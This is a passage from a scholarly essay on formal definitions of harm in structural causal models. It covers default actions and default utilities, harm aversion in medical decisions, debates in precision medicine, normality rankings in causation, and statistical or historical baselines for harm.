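The reply works, but it leaves no single answer to whether the doctor harmed the patient. The harm is 0 compared with the guidelines and 0.5 compared with no treatment, and both figures are correct. In a dispute, the hospital could cite one and the family the other. Under the default-utility definition, the verdict does not depend on the guidelines. If d is the utility of good health, the patient was harmed because the drug caused a reaction that left them below d. People can still disagree about d, but whether the doctor followed the guidelines has no bearing on its value.

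Even when the default is no treatment, the definition can miss a harm. The figure of 0.5 is an average over robust patients, who would have lived without treatment, and others, who would have died of the disease. If a post-mortem shows that a patient was not robust, the harm of treatment 2 drops to 0, even though the drug killed her. This is the preemption problem again, and Richens and colleagues deal with it by giving the evaluator a further choice.

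### Which causal paths count

The evaluator can count only some of the ways an action affects the outcome. Richens and colleagues call the result path-specific harm. To calculate it, we replace the action a with the default action ā but let the change spread only along chosen causal paths, while the variables on other paths keep their actual values.

In one example, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1 from him. Her theft puts him on his guard, which stops Eve, a better thief, from stealing both dollars. The default action is for Alice not to steal. Bob would then have ended up with nothing, so Alice's theft did no harm overall and left him $1 better off. If we ignore the theft's effect on Eve, Bob would have kept both dollars under the default, and the harm is $1.

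In a parallel example, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him, so she shoots him to give him a painless death. If the utilities are 2 if Bob lives, 1 if he dies painlessly and 0 if he dies under torture, the equations and numbers are the same as in the theft. Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's effect on Eve when they judge the theft but include it when they judge the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. The theft is therefore harmful and the shooting is not.

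Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the results, and they ask for a principled way to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who study treatment effects also choose which paths to include. This is true, but Alice's purpose separates theft from mercy killing in their examples, and neither the equations nor the utilities include it. The default-utility definition doesn't separate the cases automatically either. With d set to 2, both count as harm but not strict harm, and an evaluator who wants different verdicts has to lower d for the shooting.

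An example shows why Richens and colleagues do not hold variables fixed in every case. Suppose an officer watches a soldier drowning in a river. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the default-utility definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. If the default is to attempt a rescue, the default-action definition gives a harm of 0, because the first sniper would have shot the soldier during the attempt.

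### Weighing harm against benefit

Since most useful treatments harm someone, a doctor needs to weigh harm against benefit. Richens and colleagues define benefit by swapping the two utilities in the formula for harm, so it measures how much better the person did than she would have done under ā. They then prove that for any action a:

expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a

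In each context, a adds to the benefit if it is better than ā, to the harm if it is worse, and to neither if the two are equally good. Benefit minus harm therefore equals the difference in utility between a and ā in every context, and so also on average. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 benefits 30% of patients and harms none, while treatment 2 benefits 40% and harms 10%. For both treatments the difference is 0.3, which is the rise in the survival rate from 0.5 to 0.8.

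It follows that someone who maximises expected utility will accept any amount of additional harm in return for an equal amount of additional benefit. To represent a preference for avoiding harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty and maximise:

expected utility − λ × expected harm

They call λ the harm aversion. If λ is 0, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If λ is positive, an action scores higher than the default only if its expected benefit is more than (1 + λ) times its expected harm. They apply the rule to medicine and to an AI investment assistant, and they argue that objectives based only on actual outcomes cannot reliably replace it.

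With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. Richens and colleagues attribute this preference to doctors. But with treatment 2 as the default, treatment 2 scores 0.8 and treatment 1 scores 0.8 − 0.16λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 2. Someone who regards treatment 2 as standard care would therefore stay with it on the grounds that this avoids harm.

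The default action never incurs a harm penalty, so if it has the highest expected utility, no amount of harm aversion can justify choosing something else. Harm aversion is therefore partly a preference for the default, and how cautious it is depends on how cautious the default is.

### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues tested their rule on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used an existing statistical model, fitted to the combined results of several randomised trials, to predict how much patients' symptoms improve at each daily dose. The utility is the improvement on a standard symptom scale, and the default is a dose of zero.

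The best dose is 19.3 mg a day when λ is 0 and 17.3 mg when λ is 100. Lowering the dose enough to reduce the average improvement by 0.2% halves the expected harm, and lowering it enough to reduce the improvement by 2% removes 90% of the harm. Richens and colleagues conclude that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme levels of it.

However, the amounts of harm in this example are tiny. The model's parameters imply an average improvement of about 10.4 points at 19.3 mg and an expected harm of only about 0.005 points, because fewer than 1 in 200 patients would do worse on the drug than without it. At 17.3 mg, the improvement is about 10.3 points and the expected harm about 0.001. Because the harm is so small, λ must be as large as 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg. The example shows that a slightly lower dose can avoid most of the harm with little loss of improvement, but not that the usual dose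 is dangerous.

The figures also depend on the assumption that the random part of a patient's symptoms would be the same at any dose, so that it cancels out when we compare two doses. Nobody can check this directly, since no patient takes both doses at once. If the random part differed between doses, more patients would do worse on the drug than without it, and the expected harm would be higher.

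The choice of default matters here too. If doctors already prescribed 19.3 mg and an evaluator took that dose as the default, it would have the highest expected utility and count as causing no harm, so the rule would recommend it for every value of λ.

### If nobody gets treatment

If the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm under the default-action definition. *Quantifying Harm* presents this as a serious problem for the definition. If treatment 2 were the only one available, someone trying to minimise harm would have to withhold it, even though it raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

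The objection fails for moderate harm aversion, because Richens and colleagues do not recommend minimising harm alone. Under their rule, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the rule favours treatment when λ is below 3.

It returns when λ is large. At the value of 100 used in the dose study, treatment 2 would score −9.2 and the rule would leave every patient untreated. This λ causes no such problem in the dose study because the drug's expected benefit there is about 2,000 times its expected harm. For treatment 2, the ratio is only 4 to 1. Richens and colleagues say that a large λ is appropriate in medicine because regulators require a high ratio of benefit to harm. That requirement makes sense for treating symptoms, but it could be disastrous for a disease that kills half of the people who have it.

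An evaluator can also avoid the problem by changing the default. Giving no treatment is a sensible default when asking what a drug does to the people who take it. The treatment patients would normally receive is more suitable when asking whether a hospital harms them by turning them away. Turning everyone away then does an expected harm of 0.3 if the normal treatment is treatment 1, or 0.4 if only treatment 2 is available.

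The default-utility definition handles this case without any such change. If the options are treatment 2 and no treatment, and d is the utility of survival, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 and no treatment has one of 0.4, so minimising harm means treating the patient.

### The debate in precision medicine

Statisticians have had a similar argument about precision medicine, which aims to match treatments to individual patients. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, argues that doctors should consider how a patient would respond both with and without a treatment. Suppose that treated and untreated patients do equally well in a trial. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save some patients and kill as many others. The risks to an individual patient differ between these cases, even though the average effect is the same. Mueller and Pearl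 show that combining trial data with data on patients outside the trials can sometimes help distinguish the two.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to do real harm if doctors adopt it. They defend standard decision theory, under which the choice depends only on the likely outcomes of each available treatment, not on what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment.

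A later version of *Quantifying Harm* interprets this as a disagreement about defaults and harm aversion. Mueller and Pearl do not state an explicit rule, but they seem to favour treating a patient only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm. This makes not treating the default. Dawid and Senn would treat whenever the average effect is positive, which is the same rule with λ = 0.

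When λ, the extra weight given to harm, is 0, the default doesn't affect the decision. Benefit minus harm then equals the treatment's expected utility minus the default's, and subtracting the same number from every option's expected utility doesn't change their order. Dawid and Senn therefore don't need a default, but anyone who gives harm extra weight has to choose one.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question this extra weight. A doctor can save a life by withholding a drug from a patient it would kill or by giving it to a patient it would save, and the two seem equally valuable. A rule with a positive λ gives more weight to the first because it counts withholding the drug as doing nothing.

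Sarvet and Stensrud propose an alternative called interventionist harm, which defines a treatment as harmful if its expected utility, given what is known about the patient, is lower than that of no treatment. They argue that this definition fits medical ethics better, because doctors who impose a risk are at fault only if they depart from the standard of due care. If trials show that two treatments work equally well on average, a doctor can meet that standard with either, although some patients would have done better on the other.

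By this measure, neither treatment 1 nor treatment 2 is harmful, and the two rank equally. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether doctors are right to prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues think they are, but the preference also requires knowledge that trials don't provide. In a trial, 50% of patients would survive without treatment and 80% would survive with either treatment. For each treatment, these figures alone imply only that the share of patients who die on it but would have lived without it is between 0 and 0.2. The more precise figures of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2 come from the assumptions about resistance and allergy.

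When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the highest harm compatible with the data. This cautious approach gives a harm of 0.2 for both treatments, which removes the reason for preferring treatment 1. Doctors could restore part of that reason if they found out that patients on treatment 2 die of allergic reactions, but they would still not know how many of those patients would have survived untreated.

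In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) respond to criticism from Mueller and Pearl by proving that the two kinds of analysis always agree about whether a treatment is harmful. They conclude that supporters of either would make the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. Whether to give harm extra weight remains controversial. If treatment 2 is the only option, Dawid and Senn's rule is to use it. A doctor with a λ above 3 would refuse if the default is not to treat, but no doctor, however averse to harm, would refuse if the default is to treat.

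### Rankings that go round in a circle

In the examples so far, patients either lived or died. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show that a further problem can arise with more than two outcomes. They describe hypothetical options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The table ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

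| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), probability 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4), probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Infection resistant to strong antibiotics (2), probability 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), probability 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Infection resistant to weak antibiotics (3), probability 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), probability 1/6 |

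Sawant and Stensrud say that a treatment harms a patient if she would have had a better outcome on the existing standard of care. They then consider switching to a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms.

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. The exact share depends on which patients would have died untreated, which a trial cannot show. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics also benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. The rule therefore recommends switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so the rule also recommends switching from weak antibiotics back to no treatment.

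A ranking like this is intransitive because B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, but C is worse than A. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that the usual notion of counterfactual harm is inadequate for making decisions when more than two outcomes are possible. Ranking treatments by expected utility avoids the problem.

The example is a good reason not to decide by counting patients, but it does not refute the definition of Richens and colleagues, which adds up losses of utility. Sawant and Stensrud's rule counts dying instead of surviving with a resistant infection as one harm, the same as being cured with side effects instead of without them. If we use the ranks 1 to 6 as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. By the theorem about benefit and harm, the expected benefit and expected harm are then equal in every comparison, so no option is better than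 another by this measure.

Adding harm aversion does not make the choices cyclic again. Suppose a doctor switches treatments only if the gain in expected utility is more than λ times the expected harm, and switches from A to B and then from B to C under this test. In any context, the loss from going straight from A to C is at most the loss from A to B plus the loss from B to C. The combined gain is therefore more than λ times the expected harm of C compared with A, so C also passes the test against A. This holds for any λ ≥ 0, as long as the doctor uses the same causal model and utilities throughout.

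Adding up losses, however, requires numerical utilities, which can be hard to justify. On one scale that Sawant and Stensrud consider, the outcomes from worst to best have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, and strong antibiotics are the best option and no treatment the worst. On another, the utilities are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, and the order of the options is reversed. Both scales rank the outcomes in the same order and differ only in the distances between them. An evaluator who can rank the outcomes but cannot say how far apart they are does not have enough information to use the default-action definition, even after choosing a default.

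## Normality rankings over possible worlds

Researchers used defaults to define causation before anyone used them to define harm. Suppose someone usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but today unusually bad traffic delays her until 6:10. She would have been home on time if the roads had been clear, or if she had left at 5:20, yet people blame the traffic and not the time she left. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) connected this with the psychologists Kahneman and Miller's finding that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. Halpern proposed that a definition of causation should likewise consider only alternatives that are more normal than what happened.

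### Extended causal models

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) develop this proposal and distinguish three related ideas. A default is an assumption people make when they have no further information, for example, that a bird can fly. A feature is typical if it is characteristic of a kind of thing, as flight is of birds, even though penguins lack it. "Normal" can mean either what usually happens or what conforms to a norm. Norms include moral rules, laws, company policies and the way a heart or an engine is supposed to work. In the formal definition, individual variables have default or typical values, and whole worlds are more or less normal.

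A world assigns a value to every variable except the background ones. It need not obey the equations, so there is a world in which a cannonball strikes a living Batman without killing him. An extended causal model is a structural causal model together with a ranking of its worlds, where s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′. The ranking has to satisfy two conditions:

- Every world is at least as normal as itself.
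- If s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″.

A normality ranking does not have to rank every pair of worlds. Two worlds are incomparable if the evaluator is unwilling to say that either is more normal or that they are equally normal. As a rough guide, s is more normal than s′ if at least one variable has a more typical value in s and none has a less typical value. If some variables have more typical values in s and others have more typical values in s′, the worlds are incomparable unless there is a reason to give one difference more weight.

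Ranking worlds one by one quickly becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no variables give 32 worlds, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to order them. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) therefore assume that variables typically obey the equations, derive most of the ranking from them, and list only the exceptions. Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, combines the equations and the ranking in a single structure. Halpern and Hitchcock keep them separate so that people can disagree about what is normal while agreeing about what would happen under each intervention.

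The ranking affects condition AC2 of actual causation, which requires that the outcome change when X is changed from x to x′ with some variables held fixed. A world in which the outcome changes this way is a witness that X = x was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock also require the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. They add this requirement to the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which sometimes allows variables to be held at values they did not take, but it works equally well with the 2015 version.

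They also use the ranking to grade causes. The more normal a cause's best witness is, the more willing people should be to call it a cause. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps a supply of pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, although both usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, none are left, and the receptionist cannot write down an important message. The problem would not have arisen if either of them had left a pen. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants on average rated the claim that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 and the same claim about the assistant at −1.2. The professor's witness is more normal because only the assistant takes a pen in that world, as the policy allows, whereas the assistant's witness has only the professor taking one, which breaks the policy.

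When Sytsma and colleagues repeated the experiment, the assistant's rating was 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. It rose to 3.53 in a version where professors could take pens too, although nothing about the assistant had changed. This fits the idea that people judge causes partly by comparing them with one another.

### The unwatered flowers

A homeowner goes on holiday, the weather is hot, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, N be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and F be 1 if the flowers die. The only equation sets F = 1 if H = 1 and N = 0, and F = 0 otherwise.

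| World | H | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Witness for the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Witness for the neighbour | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By the but-for test, both the weather and the neighbour's inaction are causes. Philosophers who accept the equation still disagree about the neighbour, and Halpern and Hitchcock represent four of their positions as different rankings:

- Beebee and Moore deny that omissions are causes. On their view not acting is always more normal than acting, so the world in which the neighbour waters the flowers is less normal than what happened and cannot be a witness.
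- Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary status. The neighbour's witness is normal enough to count but less normal than the witness for the weather.
- Lewis and Schaffer regard omissions as genuine causes. The two witnesses are then about equally normal, but every other neighbour who failed to water the flowers is a cause as well.
- McGrath thinks it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. If she had promised to, watering them is at least as normal as what happened.

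The framework does not determine which of these positions is right. Only McGrath's distinguishes a neighbour who promised from one who did not, because its ranking takes the promise into account. Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss a neighbour who promises but is known to be unreliable, so she has an obligation that nobody expects her to fulfil. They suspect that she is no less to blame, but that people would see her as less of a cause and hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing her.

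### The needless antidote

An assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let P be 1 if the assassin adds poison, A be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and L be 1 if the victim lives. Then L = 1 if P = 0 or A = 1, and L = 0 otherwise.

Most people would say the antidote did not cause the victim to survive. But the equations have the same form as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started alone. When both occur, it seems reasonable to call each a cause. The 2005 definition treats the two cases alike and counts the antidote as a cause, because survival depends on it in the contingency where the assassin adds poison. The 2015 version does not allow that contingency, but it still counts the antidote and the assassin's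 restraint together as a cause.

The normality clause distinguishes the cases. Lightning and dropped matches are both atypical, so a world with neither is more normal than the actual one and can be a witness. For the antidote, the only witness is the world with poison and no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock take it to be typical that nobody puts either substance in coffee. The witness is then less typical than the actual world with respect to the poison and more typical with respect to the antidote, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote is not a cause. Halpern's 2008 version ranked every pair of worlds, so it would have had to rank the actual world as more normal than the witness, which Halpern and Hitchcock find unnatural.

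They mention another way to get the right verdict, which needs no normality ranking and which they call arguably preferable. It adds a variable M, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison, so that M = 1 if P = 1 and A = 1, and L = 1 if P = 0 or M = 1. No poison was neutralised, so M was 0. If we hold M at 0, whether the victim lives depends only on the assassin. Under the 2015 definition, the assassin's restraint is then a cause by itself, and the antidote is not part of that cause.

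### From causation to harm

The default-utility definition uses actual causation in condition H2, so an evaluator could add the normality clause there. This would distinguish Robin from the waiter even without a default utility. If Batman does not normally give away golf clubs, the world where he gives them to Robin is less normal than the actual one, so keeping them does not cause Robin to go without clubs. If customers normally tip, the world where Batman tips is more normal than the actual one, so keeping the money does cause the waiter to go without a tip.

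The clause can also help with the robber who attacks Robin because Robin has no golf club to defend himself with. Without the clause, Batman and the robber each do a harm of 0.3. In Batman's witness, he gives Robin the clubs, which is less normal than what happened, but there is no robbery, which is more normal. If the evaluator regards this world and the actual one as incomparable, Batman does no harm. In the robber's witness, the only change is that he leaves Robin alone, so his harm remains 0.3. However, an evaluator might reasonably consider a robbery a bigger departure from normality than a generous present. Batman's witness would then be more normal than what happened, and Batman would again harm Robin.

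The clause can also remove an advantage of the default-utility definition, which counts a prescription as harmful when a doctor follows the guidelines and the drug causes a severe allergic reaction. With the clause, the only witness is a world in which the doctor departs from the guidelines and the patient has no reaction. Unless the evaluator gives the reaction more weight than the departure, that world is not normal enough, and the prescription does not count as harmful.

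### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues' example of the drowning soldier is a harder test. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, S₁ and S₂ be 1 if the first and second snipers shoot, and D be 1 if the soldier dies. Richens and colleagues give these equations:

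- S₁ = R
- S₂ = 1 − R
- D = 0 if R = 1, S₁ = 0 and S₂ = 0; otherwise D = 1

| Situation | R | S₁ | S₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Officer attempts a rescue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Officer attempts a rescue, S₁ held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second sniper does not shoot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The officer's inaction is not a but-for cause of the death. But if we hold S₁ at its actual value of 0, a rescue succeeds, so the inaction is an actual cause and H2 holds. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, H1 holds for any d above 0. H3 holds too, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had actually attempted a rescue. The definition therefore implies that the officer strictly harmed the soldier.

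Richens and colleagues require d to be above 0 because the second sniper clearly harmed the soldier. As written, however, their equations count the officer, but not the sniper, as a cause of the death. If the sniper holds his fire, the officer still stays on the bank and the soldier drowns. No contingency changes this, because R and S₁ are already 0.

The model needs a variable for how the soldier dies. Let Q be 1 if he drowns, which happens if R, S₁ and S₂ are all 0. Then D = 1 if S₁, S₂ or Q is 1. In the story Q is 0, because the bullet kills him first. If we hold Q at 0 and stop the second sniper from shooting, the soldier lives, so the shot is now a cause. The officer's inaction is still a cause, and each does a harm of d.

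Whether a normality clause would clear the officer depends on whether staying on the bank is normal for him or a breach of duty, and on how the remaining variables are ranked. A ranking by values treats shooting, drowning and death as abnormal whenever they occur. A ranking by equations treats a variable as abnormal when it takes a value that its equation rules out, as when the first sniper sees a rescue attempt and does not shoot.

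| Staying on the bank | Other variables | Officer's inaction | Second sniper's shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of duty | Ranked by values | Cause | Cause |
| Breach of duty | Ranked by equations | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Normal | Ranked by values | Not a cause | Cause |
| Normal | Ranked by equations | Not a cause | Not a cause |

In the officer's witness in the first row, the officer does his duty and rescues the soldier, and there is no shooting. This witness is more normal than what happened, so the clause doesn't exclude it. Grading causes by the normality of their witnesses makes the problem worse. The officer still neglects his duty in the sniper's witness, so that witness is less normal than the officer's, and the officer ranks as a better candidate for the cause of death than the sniper who shot the soldier.

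Ranking by equations clears the officer, but it also clears the sniper. Holding a variable at its actual value makes a difference only if its equation would have given it another value. Every witness that relies on a contingency therefore violates an equation, whereas the actual world violates none. Unless the evaluator makes exceptions, such a witness is never normal enough, and little more than the but-for test remains. Batman's heart attack, for example, would no longer be a cause of his death. In Halpern and Hitchcock's own preemption example, a second assassin stands ready to poison a drink if the first does not. They avoid the problem there by making an exception to the rule that variables typically obey their equations.

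Only the third row gives the verdicts that Richens and colleagues want. It requires staying on the bank to be normal, although in their story the officer has a responsibility to help the soldier "if he can". He arguably did not breach this duty if he could not have helped, but to find that out, the evaluator has to ask what would have happened if he had tried, which is the but-for test again. Even then, the verdict depends on the officer's witness being incomparable in normality with what happened. If the evaluator decides that a killing is more abnormal than a risky rescue attempt, the officer's inaction becomes a cause once more.

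### Whether defaults belong in causation

Critics may worry that norms make causation subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, dependent on conversational context, and vague. Halpern and Hitchcock accept all this for actual causation but not for causal structure. Once the modeller has chosen suitable variables, which equations are correct is a factual question that experiments can test. Judgements of actual causation help people assign responsibility after the event. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that these judgements usually help identify what to correct, so it makes sense for norms to influence them.

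Even without a normality ranking, judgements of actual causation are partly subjective, because they depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe a car accident that a traffic engineer attributes to bad road design and a psychologist attributes to the driver's recent breakup. They concede that defaults make a model harder to justify, since the modeller must defend the ranking as well as the variables and equations.

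This defence is less helpful for harm. Beckers and colleagues want their definition of harm to be morally neutral, and a ranking based on duties would make the causal part of the definition depend on who had wronged whom.

Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that normality rankings are unclear, face counterexamples and predict conflicting intuitions where people's judgements are firm. The soldier example illustrates the last point. Hardly anyone would doubt that the second sniper caused the soldier's death, but under two of the four rankings he did not. Halpern and Hitchcock can reply that people have to defend a ranking with reasons, and that a ranking with this result is a bad one. But if the result is the only reason to reject the ranking, then the ranking is being chosen to fit the causal judgement and cannot explain it.

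In *Cause without Default*, Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) deny that defaults belong in causation. They hold that models that seem to need a ranking are usually poor, and that the remedy is to choose better variables. The antidote case supports them, because including the variable M gives the right verdict without a ranking. So does the sniper case, because the sniper counts as a cause once the model includes Q. The flowers case is harder for them, because a neighbour who promised and one who did not are related to the flowers in the same way. They can answer that both neighbours are causes but only one is to blame, much as Hanna holds that Batman harms both Robin and the waiter but owes them different things.

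Other philosophers consider defaults indispensable. In *How to trace a causal process*, Gallow (2023) argues that tracing a process from cause to effect requires a distinction between default states and departures from them. A definition of harm doesn't have to settle this dispute if its default is a level of utility, because H1 concerns how well off the person is, not what caused them to be that well off.

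Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, agree that normality affects causal judgements but object to putting frequencies and norms in a single ranking. Professors usually take pens but are not supposed to, so whether it is normal for a professor to take one depends on which sense of "normal" is meant. Halpern and Hitchcock anticipated this objection and argued that people often use one kind of norm as a substitute for the other. They admit that this can do damage, as when schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands because most people do.

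Beckers and Vennekens also object that excluding witnesses less normal than the actual world prevents typical events from ever being causes. Suppose you win a car if a ten-sided die lands below 7. Otherwise, you get 100 more throws and win only if none lands on 1. You throw a 4 and win. The throw obviously helped, but a result below 7 has a probability of 0.6, so it is typical. To lose, you would need an atypical first throw and then at least one 1. Every witness is therefore less normal than the actual world, and excluding them all implies that your throw was not a cause.

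Their alternative gives each cause a strength, which is the product of two probabilities:

strength = probability that the effect would be absent without the cause × probability that the cause would be absent

Without the successful first throw, you would almost certainly have lost, so the first probability is close to 1. The second is 0.4, so the strength is about 0.4. This method depends on every way of losing, whereas grading by the best witness depends only on the most normal one.

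Beckers and Vennekens treat norms as corrections to probabilities. They suppose that the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8, and that the norm replaces 0.7 with a number close to 0. The causal strength is then close to 1 for the professor and 0.2 for the assistant. This keeps the two kinds of normality separate in the model but doesn't weigh them against each other, because a norm, where there is one, always overrides the frequency.

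### Counting a norm twice

A ranking of worlds concerns whole situations, including how they came about, whereas a default utility concerns only how well off one person is. A more normal situation isn't always better for the person, since winning a lottery is abnormal but good for the winner, and declining health in old age is normal but bad. A ranking also has no units, so it can determine whether an event counts as a cause of a loss but not how large the loss is. A default action, unlike a ranking, is a single alternative used for comparison, even if the agent's actual action was more normal. The default-action definition has no condition about actual causation for a ranking to modify, although an evaluator could use a ranking to choose the default action ā.

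If an evaluator combines a ranking with a default utility, the same custom can affect both. The custom of tipping raises the waiter's default utility to 0.6 and also makes tipping the more normal choice. This does not inflate the harm as long as the ranking is used only to exclude witnesses. Batman's failure to tip meets both the default and normality conditions, and the harm is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, the same as without a ranking. In other cases the default utility and the ranking represent different norms. When the robber attacks Robin, the default utility reflects what Robin can expect, and the ranking reflects what Batman normally does.

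An evaluator who multiplies the harm by the strength of the cause may count the weakness of a custom twice. Suppose that where everyone tips, the default d is 0.6 and the strength is 1, so failing to tip does a harm of 0.1. Where only half of customers tip, the evaluator might lower d to 0.55, which reduces the harm to 0.05. The strength also falls to 0.5, which reduces the weighted harm to 0.025. Halving the share of customers who tip therefore cuts the weighted harm by three quarters.

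## Defaults taken from what usually happens

Neither the equations of a causal model nor the utilities determine the default, so an evaluator has to get it from another source, such as a record of what usually happens. The philosopher Robert Nozick considered such a standard in 1969 when he tried to distinguish threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, so identifying one requires a baseline for comparison. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, Nozick separated a statistical baseline, the course of events people would normally expect, from a moral baseline, the course that morality requires.

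To set a statistical default, an evaluator picks a set of cases to count, called the reference class, a period to count them over, and a statistic such as the mean or the mode (the most common value). The default can then take several forms:

- Usual outcome: the default utility d is the mean or most common utility among people in the class.
- Usual behaviour: the default action ā is what this agent, or others in the same position, most often do.
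- Historical baseline: d is the person's own utility before the event.

An evaluator can estimate any of these from records, and people with opposed moral views will calculate the same mean from the same payroll. Northcott (2015), like Richens and colleagues, makes harm relative to a comparison. He argues in *Harm and Causation* that once the comparison is specified, whether harm occurred is as objective as the counterfactuals involved. A statistical default also avoids circularity. A definition of harm that relies on our duties partly presupposes what it defines if one of those duties is not to harm people. Immerman raises this problem for moral baselines in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, though he doubts that it is fatal.

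Statistical defaults also fit how people judge pay. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone and found that respondents compared a new wage or price with a reference, such as the worker's current wage or the going rate. They write that the reference matters "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just".

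### Worse off than before

The historical baseline needs the least data, since one earlier observation of the same person is enough. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends a version of this baseline: an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. The account covers harm in some respect, not overall harm. Zhou rejects the simple but-for test of causation but otherwise leaves open which theory of causation is correct. In *What it means to suffer harm*, Zhou also defends the underlying idea that suffering harm means becoming worse off than before, while calling it "the most unpopular account".

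Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues that becoming worse off over time is necessary for harm, though not sufficient. In a preemption case, where a fire burns down a house that a second fire would otherwise have destroyed, Perry thinks the first fire plainly harmed the owner, because he had a house and now has none. This historical baseline also explains why Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, since Robin never had them. But the waiter who gets no tip has not lost anything he had before the meal, so on this baseline he is not harmed either.

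Immerman objects that a comparison over time confuses the effects of an action with everything else that happens. Suppose a patient's utility is 0.6 when her doctor starts a treatment that slows her disease. Her utility then falls to 0.4, but it would have fallen to 0.2 without the treatment. A before-and-after comparison implies that the treatment harmed her. The default-utility definition avoids this mistake even if d is set at her earlier utility of 0.6. She ends up below d, but H2 fails because the treatment did not cause her utility to be 0.4 rather than something higher.

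In his other counterexample, somebody pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and she skins her knee. Let her utility be 1 before the push, 0.9 after it and 0 if the car had hit her. If d is 1, H1 holds, and H2 holds if we keep fixed that the car did not hit her. The push therefore harms her by 0.1, but it does not strictly harm her, because she would have been worse off without it. Immerman thinks the push does no harm overall. Zhou could agree and still call the skinned knee a harm in one respect.

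Harms that leave people as they were are harder to account for. In Northcott's example, someone stops a surgeon from operating to cure a patient's blindness. The patient is blind before and after, so H1 fails and no theory of causation can help. Perry discusses a similar case, in which an injury to a woman before she conceives prevents her child from developing a second arm. He suggests, very tentatively, that the child has lost a natural potential, and that a patient whom someone prevents from healing has too. This does not obviously cover the blind patient, whose eyes would not have recovered without surgery. A body's natural potential is also presumably what usually happens in bodies of that kind, so Perry's suggestion replaces the person's own history with the usual outcome in a reference class.

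In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) partly defends the historical baseline by distinguishing being in a harmed state from being harmed by someone. If a doctor delays a patient's recovery, the patient is in a harmed state because she is worse off than before she fell ill, and the doctor makes that state last longer. Someone born with a painful condition, however, has no better earlier state to compare with. Unruh therefore adds that people also suffer harm if they are badly off in absolute terms.

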